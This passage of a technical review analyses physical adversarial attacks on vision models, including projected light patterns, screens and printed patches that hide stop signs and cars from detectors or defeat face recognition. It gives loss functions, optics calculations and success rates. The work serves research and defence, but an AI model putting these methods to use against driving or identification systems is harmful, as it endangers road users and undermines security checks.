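| Cardigan | 16 |
| Basketball | 8 |
| Mug | 4 |
| Teddy bear | 3 |

The choice of classifier mattered much less, with 17 successes out of 32 on one network and 14 on the other. The researchers attribute the differences between objects to optics, since fabric and rough surfaces respond well to projected light. An object's resemblance to the target probably matters too, because all three of the teddy bear's successes had "wool" as the target label, and three of the mug's four had "whiskey jug".

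PAPLA, the method from the study with the cups, works without a projection model. The computer projects a pattern, photographs the result, adjusts the pattern and repeats, so each photograph already includes the effects of the optics. Outdoors, the method reduced a detector's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to 0 and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. Progress was erratic because the scene kept changing between photographs, and the method cannot work on a moving target.

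More recent work has mostly made the models more detailed. *ProjAttacker* (Liu et al., 2025), which attacks face recognition, adds a function for how skin reflects and diffracts light and a simulation of the camera's image processing. *SPAA* and *VIPA* use learned simulators of the whole scene.

### Computing the image through the model

With a projection model, the attacker can search for an image much as in a digital attack, with one extra stage. The attacker starts with some projected image, *w*. The projection model, *Q*, predicts how the sign, *S*, will look under it, and the target network scores the predicted picture. The attacker then works backwards through both the network and the projection model to find how each part of *w* should change. SLAP's model therefore has to be differentiable, meaning that the attacker can calculate how a small change in the projected colour changes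 the predicted one.

In outline, SLAP chooses *w* to minimise

E[ *J*(*t*(*Q*(*S*, *w*))) ] + λ · ‖*Q*(*S*, *w*) − *S*‖ + TV(*w*).

*J* measures how strongly the network still detects a stop sign, and E averages it over random transformations, *t*, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). In SLAP these include changes of background, angle, size, rotation and brightness. The second term penalises visible change, and λ sets the size of the penalty. TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring parts of the image, so penalising it favours smooth patterns over speckled ones.

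For a detector, *J* is the sum of the stop-sign scores over every candidate box. If the attack lowered only the top score, non-maximum suppression (NMS) would keep one of the duplicate boxes instead.

Lovisotto and colleagues also restricted *w* to a grid of 25 by 25 single-colour cells. The simulated signs were between 25 and 90 pixels across, so each cell was about one camera pixel wide on the smallest sign and between three and four on the largest. Finer detail would disappear at a distance. The smoothness term serves a similar purpose, since camera blur changes the pattern less when neighbouring cells already have similar colours.

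### Results on a stop sign

Lovisotto's group tested SLAP on two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN, and on Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN, the two classifiers from Eykholt's sticker attack. The classifiers need a cropped picture of the sign. The group filmed a real stop sign indoors at five light levels from 120 to 600 lux, from up to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. They used a phone, although they had fitted the projection model with a different camera.

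The table gives the share of frames in which each network failed to recognise the sign when the attackers had computed the pattern against that same network. Each figure comes from more than 3,400 frames.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask-RCNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

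In dim light, the success rate was over 99% for every network except Mask-RCNN. It fell as the light increased, as the formula predicts, but much faster for some networks than for others. The paper's separate tests of defences give somewhat higher success rates for the undefended classifiers than the table does, such as 56.5% for Gtsrb-CNN at 300 lux, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN at 300 lux is far too large to dismiss.

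Mask-RCNN sometimes recognised stop signs by their octagonal outline alone, which projected light cannot change. The researchers also suggest that Mask-RCNN learns more robust features because it is a more complex model. However, it took about 300 milliseconds per frame, compared with 22 for YOLOv3.

The failures in brighter light have at least two causes. The reachable colours may not allow any pattern that works, or a pattern may work in simulation but fail in front of a camera. The group reported the loss at the end of each optimisation, apparently as a total for a batch of 20 simulated images, which helps to separate these causes.

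For Mask-RCNN at 300 lux, the remaining loss was 0.86, or 0.043 per image. A detection required a score of at least 0.6, so the network could have detected the sign in at most about 7% of the simulated images. In the real video, it detected the sign in 86% of frames. The optimiser had therefore found a pattern that worked in simulation at 300 lux, and most of the failure came from differences between the simulation and the filmed scene. For Gtsrb-CNN at 600 lux, the loss was 9.12, or 0.46 per image, close to that classifier's threshold of 0.5. The optimisation was already going poorly in simulation, as it would if the projector could produce too few colours on the sign.

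Patterns also transferred between networks in dim light. At 120 lux, a pattern computed against Mask-RCNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, and one computed against YOLOv3 hid it from Mask-RCNN in 73.4%. Both patterns hid the sign from Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested. However, the researchers sampled only one frame per second and excluded distances beyond 6 metres, where the service missed most unaltered signs. Patterns computed against the detectors rarely fooled the sign classifiers, with success rates between 0% and 21.5%.

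One transfer result does not fit the general trend. The YOLOv3 pattern never fooled Gtsrb-CNN at 120 lux, but the classifier missed the sign in 32.5% of frames at 600 lux, when the projection was much fainter. The researchers created the brighter settings by pointing a floodlight at the sign, but they measured their baseline without projection at 180 lux, so some of the errors at 600 lux may have had nothing to do with the projected pattern.

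For the road test, the researchers drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h on a private road shortly before sunset, with the headlights on and ambient light of about 120 lux. They reused the patterns computed indoors. Between about 18 and 7 metres from the sign, the attack succeeded in 100% of frames for the two sign classifiers and in over 77% for the two detectors. A pattern computed in one place can therefore work in another if the light level is similar.

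The test is less informative about cars. A phone inside the car recorded the video, and the researchers ran the networks on its frames, so no driving system reacted to the sign. The classifiers again received images already cropped to the sign, so they did not have to find it. The group also used the same sign as it had indoors, with the projector at about the same distance. In SLAP, training the sign classifiers on altered images stopped many of these attacks.

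### A single colour instead of a pattern

A projected attack can use a patch of one flat colour instead of a detailed pattern. In *Adversarial Color Projection*, Hu, Shi and Tian (2022) searched for the position, colour and intensity of the patch that most reduced a classifier's confidence in the correct label. The attack is black-box because the search needs only the model's predicted labels and confidence scores. The search tries many candidate settings at once and moves each one towards the best settings found so far.

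The AdvCP attack fooled ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on 97.6% of 1,000 edited images, all 74 indoor samples and 92 of 112 outdoor samples of street signs (82.14%). Any wrong label counted as a success, whereas OPAD's attacks were targeted at a specific wrong label.

AdvCP has no measured projection model. It blends the chosen colour into the picture with a simple linear formula and relies on EOT to compensate for the difference between this blend and real projected light. If the blend is an ordinary weighted average, it can darken pixels, which a projector cannot do. The digital success rate may therefore count images that no projector could produce. In the outdoor and indoor tests, the researchers also covered the whole object with colour instead of using the four-sided patches from the digital tests.

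It is also unclear how much the search for a colour contributes. When Hu and colleagues compared 27 colours on edited images, magenta had the highest success rate, at 98.1%, and mid-grey had the lowest, at 77.8%. Intensity made a much larger difference. The success rate was 24.6% at the weakest setting and 97.5% at the strongest. These results fit the finding in *Projecting Trouble* that plain white light can disrupt a classifier about as much as a computed pattern. Much of AdvCP's success probably comes from strong coloured light in general, and the search adds to it.

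### Projection onto a curved surface

A projected square stays close to a square on a flat road sign, but on a car it bends around the bodywork and looks different from each viewpoint. In *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024) tried to hide a one-tenth-scale model car from YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN. They kept SLAP's approach to colour, including the small neural network, and added a geometric mapping that predicts where each part of the projected image will appear in the camera's picture.

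The mapping uses thin-plate splines, a standard method for warping images smoothly. The researchers projected a checkerboard onto the car and marked its corners by hand in both the original image and a photograph of the car. Each pair of marks shows how far one point moved, and the spline gives a smooth displacement for the points in between. A spline can stretch one part of an image while compressing another, unlike a rotation or a change of scale, which affects the whole image uniformly. The researchers fitted a separate mapping for each viewpoint in their training images and searched for one pattern that worked across them.

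The table gives the average share of frames in which each detector missed the car at a distance of 1.5 metres, with and without the attack.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3, attack | YOLOv3, no attack | Mask-RCNN, attack | Mask-RCNN, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 59% | 0% | 46% | 26% |
| 200 lux | 31% | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| 500 lux | 23% | 0% | 18% | 25% |

The paper's reported success rate of up to 100% is for YOLOv3 at 100 lux, with the camera 1.5 to 2 metres away and within 7.5 degrees of straight on. Averages over the full range of angles are much lower. Mask-RCNN missed the model car in at least a quarter of the frames even with no attack. The projection raised that miss rate by 20 percentage points at 100 lux and 6 at 200, but lowered it at 500.

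Zhou and colleagues show that the simulated pattern on the car closely matches photographs of the real one, which is good evidence that the mapping predicts the distortion. They do not compare success rates with and without the mapping, so how much it contributes to the attack is unknown. They say the attack works only on objects that are stationary or moving slowly relative to the projector.

Results on the model car overstate what the same projector could do to a full-size car. The researchers treat 1.5 to 2.5 metres as equivalent to 15 to 25 metres on a real road, which is fair for the size of the car in the picture but not for brightness. A car ten times as long and ten times as high has 100 times the area, so a projector would need 100 times the light output to give it the same number of lux.

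### Newer detectors

Most of these tests used old networks. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and Mask-RCNN and the two sign classifiers date from 2017, so the success rates should not be taken as estimates for a current car. The limits on reachable colours still apply to newer detectors, because they depend only on the light, the surface and the camera, though a newer detector can change how large a disturbance the attacker needs.

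Some changes in detector design may have little effect on an attack. YOLO26, for example, can be trained to work without NMS, but SLAP does not rely on NMS making a mistake. It lowers the score of every candidate box, and the same kind of loss function could in principle apply to a detector that gives one box per object.

There is little direct evidence on newer detectors. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* describes a test on YOLOv11, a detector from 2024, using projected patterns computed against Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. Patterns computed against either model reduced YOLOv11's confidence in a potted plant and in a cup by 100%. Newer detectors are therefore not immune to projected light, at least indoors, at close range and with stationary objects.

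The result is otherwise hard to interpret, because the pattern worked better on YOLOv11 than on YOLOv3, the model it was computed against. It cut YOLOv3's confidence in the cup by 84%. YOLOv11 may have been less confident because the cup was brightly lit, regardless of the pattern. A comparison with plain light of the same brightness would show whether the pattern mattered.

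## Images shown on screens

A screen emits its own colours, so unlike a projected image, its image does not depend on the paint behind it. But a screen has a fixed outline and changes only the part of the scene it covers, while a projector can light a whole sign or car. People can see the screen's frame even when it is off. Glare, viewing angle and flicker also distort the image the camera records.

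### From the screen to the camera's picture

The formula for projected light needs a small change to fit a screen. A point on the screen emits *S* · *x*^γ, where *S* is its brightness at full output, and the front surface adds reflected ambient light, *R*. The ratio of the brightest point to the darkest is therefore (*S* + *R*)/*R*. This ratio is high indoors because a dark screen reflects little.

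Suppose a screen has a full brightness of 300 nits and a matt surface that scatters 5% of the light falling on it. (The brightness of a matt surface in nits is the light falling on it in lux, times the share it reflects, divided by π.) In a room at 600 lux, *R* is about 10 nits and the ratio is about 32, compared with 2.3 for SLAP's projector at the same light level. On a sunny day at 18,000 lux, *R* is about 290 nits and the ratio falls to about 2, still well above the projector's 1.04.

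In sunlight, the camera's exposure further narrows the range of brightness levels it records from the screen. A white wall that reflects 80% of 18,000 lux has a brightness of about 4,600 nits. If the camera records that wall as 250 on the 0-to-255 scale, with the same tone curve as before, it records the screen's darkest and brightest points as about 71 and 98. This leaves the attacker 27 levels, compared with about 200 in the room.

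Glossy glass is worse, because it can reflect the sun or a bright sky straight into the lens. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a patch on the back of a lead car in 14 combinations of weather and light. The patch did not fully control the following car in three of them. Heavy rain blurred it in two, and reflected low sun shifted its colours in the third.

Much of what researchers know about how images change when a camera photographs a screen comes from work with other aims. In *A Screen-Shooting Resilient Document Image Watermarking Scheme using Deep Neural Network*, Ge, Xia and colleagues (2022) tried to hide a code in a document so that it would survive being photographed on a monitor. They list distortions caused by the camera, such as noise and blur, by the angle and distance of the shot, and by the lighting. The screen adds to the lighting distortions because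 it is an uneven light source with a limited range of colours. Their training procedure imitates these distortions with random noise, blur, shifts of the image's corners, and changes in brightness, contrast and hue. This method is very close to expectation over transformation (EOT).

Viewing angle matters because a flat screen seen from 60 degrees to one side looks half as wide as it does from straight ahead, and many LCD panels lose contrast or change colour at such angles.

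Moiré, the coloured ripples that often appear in photographs of a monitor, is harder to imitate. *Video Demoireing using Focused-Defocused Dual-Camera System* (2025) explains that a screen's coloured pixels form a regular grid, as do the camera's light sensors, and that ripples can appear when the two grids have a similar spacing in the picture. The ripples' shape and size depend on the angle and distance between screen and camera, according to *Towards Efficient and Scale-Robust Ultra-High-Definition Image Demoireing* (2022). *A Systematic Scheme for Measuring the Performance of the Display-Camera Channel* (2015) points out that even a tiny camera movement can change them greatly. An attacker can therefore hardly compute them in advance for a moving car.

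One screen pixel covers one sensor pixel at a distance of *f* · *p*/*s*, where *f* is the lens's focal length, *p* the width of a screen pixel and *s* the width of a sensor pixel. With a 4 mm lens and sensor pixels 0.002 mm wide, this distance is 20 cm for a monitor with 0.1 mm pixels and 20 metres for an LED billboard with 10 mm pixels. Much further away, the camera blends neighbouring screen pixels together and the moiré ripples fade. Moiré should therefore matter little for a small screen on a car but could matter a lot for a roadside billboard.

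The refresh rate causes problems mainly in bright light, when cameras use very short exposures. A typical screen redraws its picture 60 times a second, and many screens dim by switching their backlight rapidly on and off. At such short exposures, a camera that reads its sensor row by row captures some rows while the backlight is on and others while it is off, which leaves dark bands across the screen. The longer exposures that cameras use indoors average out most of the flicker.

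### The 2020 dynamic patch

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached flat screens to a parked car to hide it from the detector YOLOv2. A printed patch goes out of view as the camera moves around the car, and a pattern that works from one angle may fail from another. The researchers therefore put one screen on the back and one on the left side, and switched the images according to the camera's position.

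The researchers computed the images by filming the car with the screens in place, marking the corners of each screen by hand in 471 frames, and pasting candidate images into the marked areas. They varied brightness and contrast at random and added noise, but did not model how the screens' colours would look to the camera. Their algorithm first computes one image per screen for the whole range of angles. It then splits the range into smaller parts and computes new images for each, until further splitting stops helping.

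The group tried images designed to reduce one of three quantities: the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, its score for "car", or the product of the two. A frame counted as a success if YOLOv2 reported no car, even if it reported a bus or a truck. The table gives the best of the three results for each view. The group filmed from four metres away in an underground car park.

| View of the car | One image per screen | Two images per screen, switched |
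|---|---|---|
| Left side | 90% | 12% |
| Back | 74% | 81% |

The paper's headline figure of up to 90% comes from an image that never changed. Switching between images helped only at the back, and the gain of seven points is small compared with the differences among the three quantities, which gave 40%, 68% and 81% with two images. Three or four images did worse than two, possibly because each had fewer training frames. The experiment is good evidence that screens can hide a car, but with only one figure reported for each setting, the evidence that switching improves the attack is weak.

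The best combination of images reached 80% over a quarter-circle around the car. On the left side, images computed to reduce only the object confidence never hid the car, so a lit screen on the door was not enough by itself to hide it.

The attack had other weaknesses. At noon on a sunny day, the best rate over the quarter-circle fell from 80% to 23%, which Hoory and colleagues attribute to brighter surroundings and reflections from the screens. The same images worked 71% of the time on a Fiat that resembled the original Hyundai and 51% on a Toyota of a different colour. They fooled the closely related YOLOv3 in at most 14% of frames and did not transfer to Mask-RCNN. A person switched the images by hand, so the group never tested whether a car could locate the camera and choose an image itself.

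### A screen that affects a separate sign

In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed the screen away from the target. They mounted a seven-inch screen on the side of a small robot car and drove it towards a junction, where a second robot car was approaching a traffic sign. The images were meant to make the second car's detector report a stop sign instead of a go-straight, turn or pedestrian sign. If the second car stopped, the first could cross ahead of it. The attackers had white-box access to the detector, a version of YOLOv5 that they had trained further on about 1,800 images.

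A screen can affect the detection of a sign it does not touch because a detector uses pixels from a wide area to score each box. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, had already used this to suppress detections across a whole picture. In tests on image files, their patch, placed at random positions, cut YOLOv3's mean average precision from 40.9 to 7.2 at the usual confidence threshold of 0.5. A copy printed on ordinary paper also suppressed detections through a webcam, though it had less influence on distant objects.

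Chahe's group had a harder task, since they wanted a particular false label in a particular place. Their objective looks at the boxes that the detector proposes around the real sign. For each box *i*, it computes

P(stop sign) · P(object) · overlap(box *i*, real sign's box),

and the attack maximises the average of this product over the highest-scoring boxes. The first two terms together are the detector's confidence in a stop sign. Overlap is the same measure that non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses.

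The objective includes the overlap term because a car may check its camera against lidar. If one image produces a stop-sign detection with confidence 0.9 and overlap 0.2, and another produces one with confidence 0.6 and overlap 0.8, the products are 0.18 and 0.48. The optimiser therefore selects the second image, whose detection is less confident but in the right place. Lidar would then detect an object where the camera detects a stop sign, because the real sign is there.

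#### Imitating the screen

The group trained a small neural network, the Screen Image Transformation Network (SIT-Net), to predict how an image on the screen would look to the second car. They displayed many patch-like images on the screen, photographed them, and straightened each photograph to line up with the original file. The network, which has only two convolutional layers, learned to turn the file into the photograph. Training penalised roughness in the output and differences between the output and the photograph, both in individual pixels and in the features that a standard image network extracts.

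SIT-Net predicts how an image shown on a screen will look to a camera, much as a projection model does for a projected image. The group used it to compute adversarial images in much the same way, placing each predicted image in the screen area of recorded driving frames. Because SIT-Net was trained on one screen and one camera, a different screen or camera would probably require new photographs.

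A patch's effect also changes as the cars and the sign move around the picture. The researchers therefore recorded lidar positions along with the video and used a standard clustering method to sort the frames by distance into near, middle and far groups. They computed one image for each group, and the attacking car displayed the one that matched the other car's position. For comparison, they also computed a printed patch and a single fixed image based on all the frames.

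The table gives the share of frames in which the detector misclassified the real sign as a stop sign with a confidence above 0.5. The researchers evaluated about 1,000 frames for each type of sign.

| Real sign | Changing images | Fixed image | Printed patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Pedestrian | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

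Changing the image helped for every sign, but the fixed image already produced most of the effect, and the choice of sign mattered more than changing the image. The 2.8-point gain for the pedestrian sign is uncertain. Even with 1,000 independent frames for each method, it would be only about 1.7 standard errors, and neighbouring video frames are far from independent.

The control had no patch, which makes it weaker than it could be. A screen showing a random pattern would have tested whether the computed image mattered or whether any bright, busy rectangle near the sign would have had the same effect. Brightness alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because the detector had to report one specific wrong label in the right place.

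Chahe and colleagues also computed images without SIT-Net. These worked when pasted into recorded frames, but their success rate on the real screen was zero. They attribute this to the pasted images being sharper and having clearer colours than the camera could record, so the optimiser relied on detail that never reached the detector. The result is strong evidence that this attack needed some model of the screen, but it does not separate the effects of colour and sharpness, because SIT-Net changes both.

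Some screen attacks don't need such a network. Hoory's group reached 80% using only random changes to brightness, contrast and noise. Their task was easier because their screens were large, sat on the target itself and only had to prevent the label "car". Using a small screen to produce a chosen label on a separate object probably requires much more accurate colour.

Chahe's group also tested the images outdoors at different times of day. They report that images computed indoors still worked but were less effective in very harsh light. They give no success rates for these tests.

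### Whether the comparison with print is fair

The printed patch never succeeded in more than 3% of frames. Chahe and colleagues computed it with a non-printability score, which penalises colours that a standard printer cannot reproduce, and they argue that this penalty left too few colours for an effective attack.

SIT-Net may also explain why the screen images did better than the printed patch, because without it they did slightly worse. The paper describes no equivalent network for the path from printer to camera, so the table apparently compares a screen that had a colour model with paper that had none. A printed patch also cannot change, so the natural comparison is with the fixed screen image, at 30.0%, rather than the changing images, at 39.9%.

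Printing alters a patch. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) shows that a photographed printout has less saturated colours than the original file. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, patches computed only on image files cut YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55 when pasted into pictures, but stickers of the same patches from an industrial printer cut it only to 0.88. About four-fifths of the effect disappeared, as one would expect if the optimisation did not account for the printer.

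There is less support for the idea that a limited set of colours is itself the problem. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out that non-printability scores normally use a fixed list of colours rather than those of the printer being used. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what their printer could produce. They then computed patches for vehicle roofs, using either the measured colours or an evenly spaced digital set, and tested them in simulated aerial images.

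The measured colours worked better against three of six models that label every pixel, and worse against two of four detectors. The detector results are weak evidence, because neither set of colours raised any detector's error rate by more than 2.6 percentage points over a control patch of the same size. Still, restricting an attack to real inks does not always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect from printed decals, but their test was too small to rule out the success rate of about 12% they had found in simulation.

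Printed patches can work when the attacker models the printing. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict how colours change between the file, the printout and the camera, much as SIT-Net does for a screen. They laid the printed patch on a table in front of a robot arm and told the robot to pick up a carrot. The robot picked up a knife in 5 of 15 trials, and the patch redirected at least one step of the robot's reasoning in 13.

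The patch's position may also matter. The patch in Chahe's experiment was not on its target. In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), a printed patch on the bonnets of the target toy cars succeeded 95.9% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a random print of the same size and shape.

These attacks had different goals and victim models, so their success rates cannot replace the missing comparison between print and screen. They do show that printed attacks can be strong. A fair test would give the printed image its own colour network and the same area, position and training frames as the fixed screen image. The screen might still work better in dim light because it emits its own light, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

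### A phone screen against a face-recognition camera

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a smartphone as the screen. Its attack, DiPA, is meant to stop a commercial face-recognition camera from recognising an enrolled user who holds the phone near their mouth. The attackers had only black-box access to the camera, so they computed the images on three published face-recognition models and relied on the errors carrying over to the camera.

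A face-recognition model turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person should give similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. DiPA chooses the phone image to minimise the similarity between the user's face with the phone image and the same face without it, summed over the three models. The models accept only pictures 112 pixels wide, so DiPA optimises a larger image and shrinks it at each step by replacing small blocks of pixels with their median.

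Five volunteers tested five personal images for each method. The camera failed to identify the volunteers correctly in 48% of trials with the standard version of DiPA, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier attacks shown on the same phone. The researchers also report that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not fool the camera, but they give no rates for these controls. If that holds, the attack depended on the computed pattern and not only on covering part of the face.

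The standard version leaves out total variation, the smoothness term. Leonenkova and colleagues reasoned that smoothness matters less on a phone than in print and that removing the term gives the optimiser more freedom, but their results do not support this choice. A second version that kept the term succeeded in 56% of trials and also produced lower similarity scores on both of the other face-recognition systems they tested.

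The difference on the camera may be chance, since eight percentage points is only two of the 25 images. But a camera also blurs fine detail on a screen, and both SLAP and Hoory's group kept the term even though neither had to print anything.

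## Fixed images that hold as the viewpoint changes

An attacker who expects the camera to move can either keep changing the image or compute one in advance that fools the model from every likely camera position. Using a single image doesn't require tracking the camera. Researchers sometimes present such attacks as a step towards dynamic scenes, although their tests have moved only the camera.

### Why a pattern fails from a new viewpoint

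If the projector and the object stay still, the same light reaches each point on the object wherever the camera is. The pattern stays in place on the surface much as paint would, but its appearance in the camera's image changes as the camera moves.

On a flat road sign, a new viewpoint stretches or shrinks the pattern as a whole, and expectation over transformation (EOT) can simulate this with random changes of angle and size. A scene with depth is harder to simulate because near points shift across the image more than far ones. When a camera moves sideways by a distance *b*, a point at distance *z* shifts by *f* · *b*/*z* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If *f* is 800 and the camera moves 20 cm, a part of the pattern on an object 0.7 metres away shifts by about 229 pixels, and a part on a wall 1 metre away shifts by 160. Two pieces that touched in the image before the move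 are then misaligned by about 69 pixels.

The object can also hide part of the pattern. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that when they moved the camera, light on the background disappeared behind a teddy bear or, in other cases, left the frame. Most real surfaces also reflect different amounts of light in different directions, so a part that stays visible may become brighter or dimmer. Finally, the object itself looks different from the side, so a pattern that weakens the features a classifier uses in the front view may have little effect on those it uses in the side view.

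### One view and one classifier

*SPAA* aims to make projected patterns both faint and effective. Its simulator, PCNet, is a neural network with two parts. One part works out which projector pixel lights each pixel in the camera image, and the other predicts the resulting colour. For each scene, the researchers trained PCNet on 500 projected images and photographs of the results, all from one camera position. They also gave it a mask of the areas the projector could reach, so the optimiser would not rely on changes in shadow.

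A targeted attack adjusts the pattern until the classifier is at least 90% confident in the attacker's label and the change has reached a set size. It then makes the pattern fainter and goes back to the first step whenever the confidence or the size of the change drops too low.

From that one position, about 1.5 metres from the objects, the method worked well. Across 13 scenes, untargeted attacks on two classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, always succeeded. Attacks on a third, Inception v3, succeeded in 11 scenes with the faintest patterns and in all 13 with stronger ones. Targeted attacks succeeded 42% to 73% of the time with the faintest patterns and 77% to 98% of the time with the strongest.

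The researchers also tried computing a digital adversarial example first, then searching for a projector image that would reproduce it. With patterns of similar strength, this two-step method had targeted success rates of 20% to 41%, compared with 68% to 92% for SPAA. In one scene, the digital example included changes in a bucket's shadow, which the projector's light could not reach.

PCNet's mapping between projector pixels and camera pixels holds for only one camera position. To predict what a camera would capture from another position, the attacker has to photograph the projected images again from that position and retrain the network.

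### One image for several classifiers

SPAA computes a separate image for each classifier. CAPAA uses the same simulator but computes one image against three classifiers, by lowering the sum of their scores for the correct label. It also multiplies each update to the image by an attention map, which marks the parts of a picture that most support a classifier's answer. This concentrates the pattern on the object, where a change of viewpoint is less likely to hide it.

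Li and colleagues tested ten objects at seven camera settings: the original position, 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and two changes of zoom. The table gives the average untargeted success rates with and without each of the two additions; SPAA has neither.

| | One image per classifier | One image for all three |
|---|---|---|
| No attention map | 64.7% | 82.0% |
| Attention map | 61.8% | 82.0% |

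The whole gain in success rate came from attacking the three classifiers together. The researchers had added the attention map to make the attack work across viewpoints, but it made the patterns fainter without raising the success rate.

That gain probably has little to do with viewpoint. Ten objects, seven camera settings and three classifiers give 210 trials at each pattern strength, and CAPAA's percentages are consistent with that total. Some of SPAA's percentages, such as 68.73%, cannot be fractions of 210 but fit 630 exactly. The researchers probably tested each of SPAA's three images on all three classifiers, which would mean that two-thirds of SPAA's trials measured transfer to a classifier the image did not target. A smaller test in the same paper supports this explanation. From the original camera position, SPAA images aimed at ResNet-18 and VGG-16 succeeded in only 44% and 50% of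 trials, compared with 100% for both in SPAA's own test.

Li's group calls CAPAA "classifier-agnostic", but the attacker needs white-box access to every classifier used to compute the image. On four other classifiers, its success rates ranged from 29% to 58%, only two to four percentage points above SPAA's. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack depends on the camera's position, because they computed each image from a single view.

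### A three-dimensional model of the scene

*VIPA*, published in November 2026, replaces PCNet with a simulator that can predict the picture from any viewpoint. Deng, Li and colleagues developed this simulator in *GS-ProCams* (2024) for ordinary projection work, such as correcting images on uneven walls. It represents the scene as many small, flat discs, each with a position, direction, size, colour and roughness. Each disc's opacity fades from the centre along a bell-shaped Gaussian curve.

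To predict one camera pixel, the simulator first draws the discs from the chosen camera position to find the surface point at that pixel. It then uses the projector's position to find which projector pixel lights that point. The rest of the calculation is close to the projection formula. Like SLAP's projection model, the simulator is differentiable.

Deng's group measured the simulator's accuracy in seven real scenes. The typical error was about 12 levels on the 0-to-255 scale at viewpoints in the training photographs and 13 at new ones (converted from signal-to-noise ratios of 26.7 and 26.1 decibels), so the simulator loses little accuracy when the camera moves. But VIPA's patterns change the camera's picture by only about 2.6 levels on the same measure. Errors that are the same with and without the pattern do little harm, because the optimiser depends on the difference the pattern makes.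 Other errors could easily obscure such a small change, which may be one reason that targeted attacks remain difficult.

#### Averaging over 18 views

The researchers photographed each scene from 18 positions to train the simulator, and then computed one image for all 18. For an untargeted attack, the image *x* should minimise

(1/18) · Σ*ᵥ* Σ*ₖ* *wₖ* · *zₖ*(*R*(*x*, *v*)).

*R*(*x*, *v*) is the simulated picture from view *v*, *zₖ* is classifier *k*'s raw score for the correct label, and *wₖ* is the weight given to that classifier. This is the same kind of average as in EOT, but the views come from a reconstruction of the actual scene instead of from random distortions of a flat picture. The optimiser also takes steps that make the pattern fainter, as in SPAA.

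The test used three classifiers (Inception v3, ViT and ConvNeXt v2) and five scenes, each photographed from 20 new positions. At each position, the researchers projected every method's images in turn. The table shows success rates averaged over three pattern strengths, with each scene's target label in brackets.

| Scene | SPAA, untargeted | CAPAA, untargeted | VIPA, untargeted | SPAA, targeted | CAPAA, targeted | VIPA, targeted |
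|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrobe (barrel) | 52.8% | 49.4% | 70.6% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 18.3% |
| Envelope (file) | 62.8% | 65.0% | 76.1% | 7.8% | 17.2% | 28.3% |
| Hair spray (cocktail shaker) | 46.7% | 59.4% | 63.3% | 12.8% | 23.9% | 40.0% |
| Jersey (sweatshirt) | 70.0% | 53.9% | 91.1% | 5.0% | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| Water jug (coffeepot) | 59.4% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 17.8% |
| Average | 58.3% | 56.9% | 74.9% | 7.2% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

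VIPA had the highest success rate in every scene for both kinds of attack. Its patterns were no more visible on average than those of the other two methods, so its higher success rate was not simply due to stronger light. All the methods were tested from the same camera positions, so this is good evidence that VIPA works better from new viewpoints.

The untargeted rates are less certain, because the researchers do not report how often the classifiers erred without an attack. They defined each classifier's correct label as the one it gave most often across the views under plain grey light. If a classifier gave a different label from an awkward angle with no pattern, the same mistake during an attack would count as a success. Eykholt's group excluded such cases from its sticker tests. Targeted attacks are less affected, since a classifier is unlikely to pick the attacker's label by accident,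 except perhaps when the two objects look alike, as a jersey and a sweatshirt do.

In this test, CAPAA's untargeted success rate was slightly below SPAA's. Each SPAA image was apparently tested only on the classifier it was designed to fool, so the result supports the view that SPAA's low score in the CAPAA paper came largely from poor transfer between classifiers. CAPAA still had a clearly higher success rate in targeted attacks.

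Attacking several classifiers together may still help an image survive a change of viewpoint. When VIPA computed a separate image for each classifier instead of one for all three, untargeted success fell from 74.9% to 67.1% and targeted success from 32.0% to 21.8%. An image that must fool all three may depend less on the peculiarities of any one classifier, which may be the first thing to fail from a new angle. However, the joint images were also slightly stronger, which may explain some of the difference. VIPA was tested only on the three classifiers it attacked, so CAPAA's results are better evidence on unfamiliar models.

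#### How many views the attacker needs

The researchers then varied the number of views in the average. They had already taken the original scenes apart, so they built three new ones.

| Views in the average | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

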